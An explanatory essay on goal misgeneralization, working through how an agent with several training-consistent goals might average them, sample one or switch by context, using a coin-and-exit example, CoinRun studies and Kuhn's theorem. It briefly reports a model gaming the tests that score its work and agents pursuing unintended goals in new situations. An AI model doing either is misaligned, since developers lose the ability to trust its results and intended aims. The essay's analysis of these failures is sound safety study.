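# How an agent acts on a mixture of goals: averaging them, sampling one, or switching by context

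## Why training can leave an agent's goal undecided

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that brought reward become more frequent. Developers choose the reward, but they do not directly choose what the finished agent will pursue. An agent may collect full reward all through training and then, in a new kind of situation, competently pursue something its developers never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it can happen because training data are often consistent with more than one goal.

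When several goals fit an agent's training, the agent still has to choose actions. It could maximize a weighted average of the goals, pick one at random and stick to it, or pursue different goals in different circumstances. Whether its behavior is cautious, safe or easy to exploit depends on which of these it does.

### Goals, policies and Bayes' rule

Here, a *goal* is a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes whose scores an agent's behavior tends to maximize. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally as a function that assigns a number to each step from one state, through an action, to the next state. Because the definition is about behavior, an agent can have a goal that is not written explicitly anywhere in its program. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history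 of observations and actions. *Off-distribution* situations are of a kind that did not occur in training.

Now take the training data D, meaning the situations that came up together with the actions that training reinforced in them. Each candidate goal g has a *prior* probability P(g), its weight before the data. Its *posterior* probability is its weight once the data have come in, and Bayes' rule gives it in one line:

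P(g | D) = P(D | g) × P(g) / P(D)

The term P(D | g), the likelihood, is the probability of the recorded actions for an agent that pursues g. P(D) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

P(g₁ | D) / P(g₂ | D) = [P(D | g₁) / P(D | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

If the recorded actions are equally probable under both goals, the first bracket equals 1 and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors. Suppose that "get the coin" starts with a weight of 0.06 and "reach the exit" with 0.04, while the other 0.90 lies on goals that conflict with the data. Training reduces the 0.90 to zero, and the other two weights grow to 0.6 and 0.4. Their odds remain three to two even after a million levels, because more levels of the same kind don't favor either goal. The *posterior mixture* consists of all the candidates that fit the data, weighted by their posterior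 probabilities. The candidates may be goals or whole trained networks.

Training can favor one of two goals even when the same action is best under both. A common model of behavior assumes that agents make mistakes, but make worse ones less often: the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) gives the posterior probability of a goal g under this model as proportional to P(g) × exp(total reward under g) / Z, where Z sums the same exponential over every available course of action. Two goals can share a best route but differ in how badly they score the alternatives. Flawless behavior is then more probable under the goal that penalizes mistakes more, so the odds shift toward that goal. The odds don't change when both goals give the same score to everything that can happen in training, as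 in the coin example below.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem without probabilities. It calls two objectives "goal-environment ambiguous" if they have the same optimal policies on every training input. An unintended objective can be ambiguous with the intended one in this sense and still diverge sharply from it on some other input. In that case, if the training procedure may return any capable agent that does well in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective.

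Training can leave the goal undecided even when the right and wrong goals don't overlap perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training level "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the wrong goal does clearly badly by the right one. They prove that when the share of such levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that pursues only the wrong goal can still pass as good enough. For example, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1, an algorithm that only gets within 0.02 of the best average cannot be relied on to exclude a goal that fails in 2% of levels. They assume nothing about which policies training tends to find, so the theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is. They also study a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short. In theory this prevents the failure,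 but in their experiments the failure became rarer and still occurred.

When several goals score equally well in training, which one the agent learns depends on the prior, meaning whatever makes training settle on one solution over another. In a neural network, nobody writes this prior down. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which drives training is likely to produce, says the prior includes the habits a language model picks up from human text before reinforcement learning, the simplicity of a motivation, and how quickly a network can act on it. The essay compares training to Bayesian inference but calls the analogy rough, which seems right. *What goals will AIs have?*, a catalogue of hypotheses about a fictional future system, also concludes that the prior determines what an agent does outside the training distribution, because reward does not constrain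 its behavior there.

### A coin, an exit and three routes

In every training level of a simple game, a coin lies beside the exit. An agent that gets the coin therefore also reaches the exit, and both goals give the same reward for everything the agent can do. After training, "get the coin" has a weight of 0.6 and "reach the exit" has 0.4. In a new level, the coin and the exit are far apart, and only three routes earn any reward. One leads straight to the coin and another straight to the exit, but the agent has time for only one of these. The third is slow and visits both places late, so it earns 0.7 under either goal. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

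| Route | Payoff for "get the coin" (weight 0.6) | Payoff for "reach the exit" (weight 0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin route | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Exit route | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Slow route | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Here is what an agent does in the new level under each of four rules.

| Rule | How it works | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Choose the action with the highest weighted average value across the goals | Slow route, always |
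| Committed sampling | Draw one goal at random by its weight and pursue only that goal for a stated period, here one level | Coin route 60% of the time, exit route 40% |
| Voting rule | Choose the action that the largest total weight of goals ranks first | Coin route, always |
| Context switching | Pursue one goal when some cue is present and another when it is absent | Coin route if, say, a lamp is lit; exit route if it is dark |

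Every row has the same goals, weights and payoffs, but the behavior differs. Only averaging ever picks the slow route, which ranks second under both goals. The voting rule does not account for how much the outvoted goal loses. It would still choose the coin route if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49, whereas a committed sampler's frequencies would change with the weights.

Unlike the other three, context switching does not use the weights. A cue determines which goal the agent pursues, and the cue can be accidental. An agent that goes for the coin under a lit lamp and for the exit in the dark would have behaved perfectly in every training level, since going for either meant getting both. Training is therefore no more likely to remove this agent than to remove one that always wants the coin. *What goals will AIs have?* allows for future systems with either "weighted compromises", in which a system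 balances several goals all the time, or "if-else compromises", in which the circumstances determine which goal it serves.

### The CoinRun experiment and what later work found

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the video game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

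The same group then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, and 2% was enough to improve the results greatly. This is unsurprising under Bayes' rule. Suppose training reinforces a run to the coin in one level where the coin and the exit are apart, and that such a run has a probability of 0.9 under the coin goal and 0.1 under the exit goal. That single level raises the odds of the coin goal over the exit goal from 1.5 to 13.5, and the weight of the coin goal from 0.6 to 0.93.

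It was hard to tell which wrong goal the agents had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was present. "Move right", "get to the wall" and "get the coin" had all fitted the training levels, and two parts of the same system had learned different ones. The example with two goals simplifies this case.

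Later work has mostly confirmed the result and narrowed its conditions. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an ordinary agent's success was luck. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a crude baseline that only moved or jumped to the right. Their own method compared unlabelled images from the new levels with the rewarded situations of training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand end. An agent that maximized the plain average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels, and one that trained on the correct candidate, after a human had pointed it out, got it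 in 71.70%. These figures come from a company testing a proprietary algorithm on one game, and the method had access to the new levels, though not to their rewards, but they do show an agent averaging two goals that training had left undecided.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to showing a set of weights like 0.6 and 0.4. They trained batches of 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed is the number that determines a network's starting values and the levels it trains on. They then gave the agents a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went for the line and others for the gem, because screens encode yellow as red plus green, and a network can learn to detect it through either channel. When the choice was between a red line and a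 green line on a black background, the agents divided roughly evenly, and many individual agents had no strong preference. The same training procedure had produced a range of goals, and which one an agent got depended largely on chance.

A posterior over goals is a useful model of what training leaves open, but training does not literally compute one. In the newest of these studies, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each, and then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. The choices were fairly orderly, in that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Agents often kept what they had learned to value in the first stage, and where the two targets shared a feature,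 reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Bayes' rule, by contrast, gives the same posterior whatever the order of the data.

All of this evidence comes from small networks in simple games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization.

### Whose uncertainty the weights describe

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 may describe an observer's uncertainty about which goal a network has, even if the network has only one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer can know. It assumes an AI system with one internal model of the world and an outsider who has seen everything the system does in training. In its example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Two internal models fit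 every observation, but they differ on what happens when a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.8; under the other, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. The system has one of these models, so its choice is clear, but the outsider cannot tell which treatment it will choose. The uncertainty here is about the system's beliefs about the world, but an observer who is unsure about its goal is in the same position.

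Forecasts of what future systems will want express this kind of uncertainty. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario project about advanced AI, says its team is "extremely uncertain" about the goals of the systems it imagines, which does not imply that the systems themselves would be uncertain. A more immediate case is a model that games the tests used to score its work. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motivations, points out that a general drive for reward and a set of narrow habits tuned to the training tasks can both produce this behavior. The two would generalize very differently, but the observed behavior does not distinguish them.

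An agent can itself be uncertain about what it should pursue. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine both work toward the human's objective, but only the human knows it at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task, where the hidden objective could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. The machine has to act on probabilities over the possible objectives, of which there are about 10^400 in that paper's main environment. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the machine revises these probabilities after each thing the human does, and the human's best strategy depends on what the machine currently believes. These probabilities are part of the machine's decision-making, whereas an observer's probabilities about an agent's goal exist only in the observer's mind.

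Suppose, in the coin example, that ten training runs produce six networks that seek the coin and four that seek the exit. An observer who picks one at random should assign a probability of 0.6 to its seeking the coin, but none of the ten will ever take the slow route. A single agent that averages the two goals with weights 0.6 and 0.4 takes that route every time. If each network plays one level once, the ten networks look exactly like ten runs of a committed sampler. To see the difference, an experimenter has to put the same network through the same level repeatedly, because a single-minded network repeats its route while a sampler's route varies.

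An agent that is unsure of its goal can also gain by asking. If it learned which goal was right before setting out, it would get 1 instead of the 0.7 it gets from the slow route. Another agent might take the slow route because it is certain that it values both the coin and the exit, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Asking would only delay that agent, because it has nothing to learn about its goal.

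## What a posterior mixture does when it acts

In the coin example, suppose two trained networks represent the two goals. The coin network has a weight of 0.6 and the exit network has a weight of 0.4. In the new level, the coin is to the left and the exit is to the right, and for now the agent can only step left or right. At every step, the coin network goes left with probability 0.9 and the exit network goes left with probability 0.2.

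One way to act on this mixture is committed sampling, which draws one network at the start and uses it for the whole level. Another is to run both networks at every step, average their action probabilities by weight, and sample an action from the result. Whether the two methods produce the same behavior depends on whether and how the weights change after each move.

### One draw and step-by-step mixing

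Suppose the coin network plays 60 of 100 levels and the exit network plays the other 40. The coin network starts with a left step in 54 of its levels, and the exit network does so in 8. The coin network is therefore playing in 54 of the 62 levels that start with a left step, or 87%. Anyone predicting the second step in those levels should give the coin network a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.6.

The general argument has the same shape. Call the coin network 1 and the exit network 2, with starting weights w₁ and w₂. Let π₁(a | h) be the probability that network 1 takes action a after history h, and let μ(o | h, a) be the probability that the environment then returns observation o. If network 1 plays the whole level, the probability of a particular history is a product of two brackets:

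P(history | network 1) = [π₁(a₁) × π₁(a₂ | h₁) × …] × [μ(o₁ | a₁) × μ(o₂ | h₁, a₂) × …]

Call the first bracket A₁ and the second M. For network 2, the first bracket becomes A₂, but M stays the same, because the environment's response depends on the action and not on which network chose it. Drawing a network by its weight and letting it play therefore gives the history this probability:

P(history) = M × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)

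The probability of the next action a is the probability of the history with a added, divided by the probability of the history alone. M appears above and below the line, so it cancels:

P(a | history) = [w₁A₁ × π₁(a | h) + w₂A₂ × π₂(a | h)] / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)

This is a mixture of the two networks' action probabilities. Network 1's weight is w₁A₁ / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂), where w₁ is its starting weight and A₁ is the probability it gave to the agent's past actions. The denominator makes the two weights sum to one. The agent can compute the mixture without a model of the environment.

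An agent can also mix the networks' action probabilities with these weights at every step, without ever drawing a network. In the product of its step probabilities, the denominator of each step cancels the numerator of the step before, which leaves M × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂). Every history therefore has the same probability as under the single draw, and everything that depends on the history, such as how often the agent reaches the coin, is also the same.

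Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use this formula to build a poker program. The program has to play an average of all its past strategies, where averaging means picking one past strategy for a whole game. They let the past strategies play whole games, store the moves, and train a network to imitate them, without computing the weights. A strategy that rarely reaches a position contributes few examples of what to do there, so the data already weights each strategy by how often it reaches that position. The method came close to an equilibrium in a small version of poker, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. This kind of training also means that a single network can behave like a mixture if its training examples came from one.

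### Frozen and updated weights

After a left step, the coin network's share is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the exit network's is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the coin weight is 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. After a second left step it is 0.97, and after five it is above 0.999. If the first step goes right instead, the coin weight drops to 0.16. Within a few steps, the agent is acting almost entirely on one network.

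With frozen weights, the coin weight stays at 0.6 whatever the agent has done, and the agent goes left with probability 0.62 at every step. This is equivalent to resampling, which means drawing a new network before each step and using it for that step only. Here are the probabilities for the first two steps.

| First two steps | Updated weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.50 | 0.38 |
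| One step each way | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Right, right | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Both agents go left 62% of the time at the first step and at the second, so an observer who records only how often each action occurs cannot tell them apart. They differ in how the steps within a run are correlated. Over ten steps, an agent with updated weights goes left about nine times or about two. An agent with frozen weights goes left about six times, so it ends a couple of steps from where it began. How much this wavering hurts performance depends on the task.

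Engineers who combine several networks also choose between updated and frozen weights. A translation program produces a sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its tokens correspond to actions. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ten copies of a translation network from different random starting values and combined them both ways. Averaging whole-sentence probabilities assumes that one network wrote the whole sentence, which gives updated weights. Averaging afresh at every token gives frozen weights. Fairseq, a standard toolkit, used this method at the time. From English to German, a single network scored 28.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The ensemble scored 29.9 with updated weights and 30.1 with frozen ones. Malinin and Gales also combined six speech recognition networks.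 On the easier test set, a single network got 5.6% of words wrong, against 4.5% with updated weights and 4.2% with frozen ones.

The frozen version did slightly better, even though it represents the posterior less faithfully. Malinin and Gales suspect that the reason is their search procedure, which builds a probable sentence token by token instead of drawing one at random. A small gap is also unsurprising because, if all the networks give the agent's past actions the same probability, A₁ equals A₂ and the weights don't move. The networks mostly agree on material like the training data, so the choice of method hardly matters there. The two methods give different results off-distribution, when the goals conflict.

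### Kuhn's theorem and the need for memory

Game theorists call the equivalence Kuhn's theorem, after Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper. A pure strategy fixes one action for every situation the player might face. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) distinguishes two ways to randomize. Under a mixed strategy, the player picks a pure strategy at random before the game and follows it throughout. Under a behavior strategy, the player makes a fresh random choice at each decision. Kuhn's theorem is that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy and vice versa. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets anything it knew earlier in the game, including its own moves. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every course of play, whatever the opponent does.

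The derivation above goes from one draw to many. To go the other way, one can make all of an erratic network's random draws before the level starts and record the results. Fixing those results gives a deterministic strategy, so running the network amounts to drawing one such strategy at random. Main and Randour point out in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that the number of strategies may be infinite, as it is for a player who flips a coin in every round of an endless game.

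The theorem also holds in other kinds of games. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove it for continuous actions such as steering angles, and also prove the converse, that the equivalence requires perfect recall. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends it to players who may be unaware of parts of the game, again provided they have perfect recall.

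Without memory it breaks down in both directions. Suppose a level has two junctions that look identical, and the agent cannot remember whether it has already passed one. Suppose also that the coin network now always turns left and the exit network always turns right. Drawing one network gives left-left in 60% of levels and right-right in 40%. A memoryless agent that randomizes at each junction cannot match this, because it can set only its probability p of turning left. With p = 0.6 it turns once each way in 48% of levels, and it can avoid such mixed routes only with a p of 0 or 1, which makes it take the same route in every level. Conversely, a deterministic network without memory must do the same thing at both junctions, so drawing one such network can never produce a left turn followed by a right turn, which the agent with p = 0.6 does in 24% of levels.

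A committed sampler needs to remember only which network it drew. If that network is the one the developers trained and deployed, its parameters already record the draw. A step-by-step mixer has to remember its past actions. In the coin example, the numbers of left and right steps are enough. The odds of the coin network start at 1.5, each left step multiplies them by 4.5, and each right step divides them by 8. Over an endless level these odds can take infinitely many values, but an agent with finitely many memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them can produce only finitely many different action probabilities, so it can never match the mixture exactly. Main and Randour prove a general result for such finite-memory agents: combining a random start with random actions allows behavior that random actions alone cannot reproduce. In practice a rough count would be enough, since the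 weight on the coin network is soon close to 0 or 1.

Memory also determines how long the commitment lasts. If the agent's record of its own actions starts blank in every level, the agent behaves as though it drew a new network each time, whereas if the record carries over, the agent behaves as though it drew one network and kept it.

### What the agent's own actions are evidence of

After one left step, the coin weight of 0.87 is the correct probability that the step came from the coin network. It is not evidence about which goal the developers intended, because the draw was random and unrelated to their intention. If the probability that they meant the coin was 0.6 before the step, it is still 0.6 afterwards. The two probabilities are easy to confuse because both start at 0.6.

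Confusing them can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent that averages sets out on the slow route, which begins with a left step, as the coin route does. The agent takes the step, counts it as evidence for the coin goal, and raises that goal's weight to 0.87. The coin route now has an average of 0.87 and the slow route still has 0.7, so the agent turns off toward the coin, even though it has learned nothing about its goal.

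Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, compare this to a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to simulate more. She would not add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, because the simulation only reflects what the model already contained. The same left step would be real evidence if someone who knew the right goal had taken it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build this distinction into an agent that imitates a human demonstrator and sometimes asks the demonstrator to act. The agent updates its weights over possible demonstrators by the same multiplication as above, but only on steps the demonstrator chose. The coin weight therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.87 if the demonstrator steps left, but stays at 0.6 if the imitator does.

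Observations can also be evidence when the hypotheses assign them different probabilities. In the derivation, the environment's probabilities canceled because both networks faced the same environment. Ortega and Braun consider a set of possible environments, each paired with a policy that suits it, so the environment's terms differ between hypotheses and no longer cancel. In the coin example, suppose a chime sounds after the first step with probability 0.5 if the coin counts in this level and 0.25 if the exit does. The agent steps left and hears the chime.

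| What the agent updates on | Coin to exit | Coin weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 : 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Its own left step | 0.54 : 0.08 | 0.87 |
| The left step and the chime | 0.27 : 0.02 | 0.93 |
| The chime only | 0.30 : 0.10 | 0.75 |

If the question is which goal is right, the answer is 0.75. Ortega and Braun reach it by treating actions as interventions. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, an intervention is a value that someone sets, so it carries no information about its usual causes. The agent's observations therefore change the weights, but its own actions don't. Their agent resamples, drawing a policy at every step according to weights computed this way and taking the action that policy suggests.

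Whether such an agent ever settles on one policy depends on what it observes. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), which derives the same rule, proves that the agent's behavior converges to the right policy under certain conditions, one of which is that any two hypotheses the agent cannot tell apart must share the same policy. This guarantee doesn't cover the coin level without the chime, because nothing there distinguishes the two goals but they call for different routes. The agent would keep resampling for as long as the level lasted.

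An agent that needs both steady behavior and sound inference should therefore keep two sets of weights. One set tracks which network the agent is following and changes with its own actions. The other tracks which goal is right and changes with observations and with the actions of people who know the goal. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its own behavior instead of planning, has a similar separation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as uncertain of its own strategy even as it selects each move, and as using one mixture over policies to predict itself and another over environments to predict everything else.

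When the agent updates on its own actions, the weights also stay the same on average. The agent goes left with probability 0.62, which raises the coin weight to 0.87, and right with probability 0.38, which lowers it to 0.16. The average is 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16 = 0.6, the starting weight. The weight changes in any particular run, but nobody can say beforehand whether it will rise or fall.

Researchers can test this in systems that continually read their own output, as language models do. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, asked language models to continue a series of data points whose order carried no information. They compared a model's direct prediction with the one it made after first generating some of the missing points itself, averaged over many attempts. For a Bayesian predictor, the two are equal. The predictions of Llama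 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted in some settings, mainly when the models generated long series. The test used simple synthetic data, and newer models have since replaced all four, but the result is a reason not to assume that a language model reading its own output updates its mixture weights as the formula requires.

The rule that an agent's actions give it no evidence about the world has one real exception, which arises when another agent is likely to make the same choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. If two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, then one copy's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. In the coin level, an agent that steps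 left might likewise expect a second agent from the same training process to step left, which would matter if the passage were too narrow for both. But that is evidence about the other agent, and the step would be evidence about the right goal only if something connected the draw of the agent's network with the developers' intention. Nothing in the coin example does.

### Averaging the actions themselves

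All the mixtures so far average probabilities, so the agent takes an action that at least one of the networks might have taken. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the agent can also average the actions themselves. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead. The coin network steers 30 degrees left to get around it, and the exit network steers 30 degrees right. The weighted mean is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = 6 degrees left, so the agent hits the pillar, which neither network would have done, and earns nothing under either goal.

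Taking the mean of the networks' proposals makes sense when they are scattered around a single good answer, but it fails when a bad answer lies between two good ones. Averaging values would instead have given steering 6 degrees left a value of zero, because its payoff is zero under both goals. The slow route wins when values are averaged because of its payoffs, not because it is a middle course between the other two.

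Another shortcut is to average the probabilities and always take the most probable action. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) does this with a posterior over small programs that could have produced an expert's demonstrations, and reports modest gains over using the single most probable program. In the coin example, left has an average probability of 0.62, so the agent would go left every time. When every network puts all its probability on one action, the average probability of an action is the total weight of the networks that choose it, so the shortcut is the same as the voting rule.

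The shortcut can pick a compromise when the networks spread their probability more evenly across routes. Suppose the coin network chooses the coin, slow and exit routes with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the exit network chooses them with probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The weighted averages are 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23, so the slow route wins because both networks give it a high probability, although neither ranks it first. If training had concentrated more of each network's probability on its top route, the coin route would win, even though the payoffs would be the same.

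### Which rule each reading yields

The phrase "posterior mixture" does not determine how an agent acts. One has to know what the weights describe and who uses them.

The weights in a posterior mixture often describe an observer's uncertainty about one trained network. On this reading, training drew one network from the posterior and the developers deployed it, which is committed sampling with a draw that lasts for the network's lifetime. This assumes that gradient descent, the usual training method, draws networks in proportion to their posterior probability, which is still an open question. Malinin and Gales treat their separately trained networks as samples from an approximation to the posterior, because exact Bayesian inference is intractable for neural networks. If the assumption is wrong, the proportions of coin networks and exit networks change, but each network still has one policy.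 That policy need not serve one goal, since a network can learn to imitate a mixture, as Heinrich and Silver's did.

An ensemble is different because several networks are present when the agent acts. It commits to one goal if its mixture weights update on the agent's own actions, and keeps resampling goals if those weights stay frozen. Both results hold even if none of the networks contains anything about payoffs.

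An agent can average the values of actions only if the posterior is its own belief about its reward. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff, as Bayesian agents normally do, provided that the goals measure payoff on a common scale. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes an agent that plans with a mixture of environment models instead of committing to one, and proves that the mixture is itself an environment model. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) applies the idea to an agent that has seen only some of the situations it will face. It models each new episode as a draw of one task from the posterior. The task then stays fixed while the agent acts without knowing which one it got. The environment determines the task, and the agent chooses actions that do well on average over the possible tasks.

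| What the weights describe | Acting rule | Behavior in the coin level |
|---|---|---|
| An observer's uncertainty about one trained network | Committed sampling, one draw for the network's lifetime | The same network every time: coin in 60% of training runs, exit in 40% |
| An ensemble with updated weights | Committed sampling, one draw for as long as the agent's record of its actions lasts | Heads for the coin in 60% of levels, for the exit in 40% |
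| An ensemble with frozen weights | Resampling | Wavers, with 62% of steps to the left |
| An ensemble whose most probable action the agent takes | Voting rule, if the networks are single-minded | Heads for the coin every time |
| The agent's own belief about its reward | Averaging | Takes the slow route every time |

The upper rows don't contain enough information to calculate the last one. The action probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 show what each network tends to do, but not the value of 0.7 that makes the slow route attractive. A network that heads for the coin nine times out of ten might assign the slow route almost the same value as the coin, or no value at all, and the agent that averages would act differently in the two cases.

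## Maximizing the average of the goals

An agent that averages its goals finds the slow route in the coin example, but its behavior doesn't show that it is uncertain about them. It behaves exactly like an agent with one goal, unless it can still learn about which goal is right.

### How several goals become one reward

Let goal g have weight w_g, and let R_g be the reward it gives to each step. The value of a policy under g is the expected sum of these rewards. An averaging agent looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum of the values:

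Σ_g w_g × E[Σ_t R_g(step t)] = E[Σ_t Σ_g w_g × R_g(step t)]

The two sides are equal because expectation is linear, which means that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations and constant factors can move inside. On the right, the inner sum Σ_g w_g × R_g gives one number for each step, so it is a reward function. A policy that is best for the average of the goals is therefore also best for this one averaged reward.

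In the coin example, the averaged reward is 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the exit. An agent that is certain it values the coin and the exit in these proportions would also take the slow route every time.

The derivation assumes that the weights stay the same whatever happens, that the environment responds to actions in the same way under every goal, and that all the goals discount future rewards at the same rate. If the discount rates differ, the averaged reward for a step depends on when the step occurs.

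Averaging is convenient because ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize a weighted sum of rewards, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which studies agents that divide their belief between ethical theories. But this is a drawback if uncertainty is meant to change what the agent does, because the agent acts as if it were certain of the average reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and for keeping off the grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and there is none in training, so the training behavior is consistent with any reward for lava. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a reward of −10 for crossing lava and a reward of +10. The average is zero, so the robot walks through lava as if it were sure that lava is harmless.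 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior instead of maximizing the average.

### When evidence about the goal is still to come

The agent's uncertainty affects its behavior if the agent can learn more before committing. If the coin goal has weight w, the three routes have averages of w, 1 − w and 0.7, so the slow route is best when w is between 0.3 and 0.7. Evidence is useful to the agent only if it might push w out of this range, because otherwise the agent would take the slow route anyway.

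The chime from the previous section sounds after the first step with probability 0.5 if the coin counts and 0.25 if the exit does. The coin route and the slow route both begin with a left step, so the agent can step left and listen before choosing between them. If it hears the chime, which happens with probability 0.4, the coin weight rises to 0.75 and the agent goes for the coin. Otherwise the weight falls to 0.5 and the agent stays on the slow route. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is 0.02 more than taking the slow route without listening. Asking an informant who is right 80% of the time would instead raise the expected payoff to 0.8, so the answer would be worth 0.1.

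Averaging the two goals into one reward doesn't work here because the environment gives different observations under each goal, and the agent can make its plan depend on what it observes.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of a personal assistant that books flights. The options cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours, respectively. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheap ones. Her stated preference suggests a reward function that subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, while her past choices suggest one that subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. If the assistant gives the two equal weight and has to book at once, the averaged reward subtracts 5 points per dollar and 5 per hour, and the best choice is the $2, five-hour flight, which scores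 −35. If the assistant knew which reward was right, it would book either the shortest flight or the cheapest one and score −18, so asking Alice is worth up to 17 points.

An agent that maximizes the average of its possible goals has to earn reward now, learn about its goal, and avoid steps that would make one of the possible goals unattainable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that it can't learn everything first, because users wouldn't want a household robot to find out how to paint the walls before baking a cake. They also say that existing algorithms for the full problem need a lot of computation and work only where the agent has no options to preserve, so they analyze learning and preserving options separately.

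### The scale problem

The weighted average depends on the units in which each goal measures its payoffs, and those units can be arbitrary. If one multiplies every payoff of the exit goal by 4, an agent with only that goal behaves exactly as before. It still prefers the exit route to the slow route and the slow route to the coin route, and it accepts the same gambles. But the averaging agent changes its choice:

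| Exit goal multiplied by | Coin route | Exit route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 | Coin route |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Slow route |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.26 | Slow route |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.54 | Exit route |

For a multiplier c, the exit route averages 0.4c and the slow route averages 0.42 + 0.28c, so the exit route is ahead when c is greater than 3.5. The coin route wins when c is below about 0.64. Ecoffet and Lehman describe the extreme case of two theories, one measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger, so it determines almost every choice.

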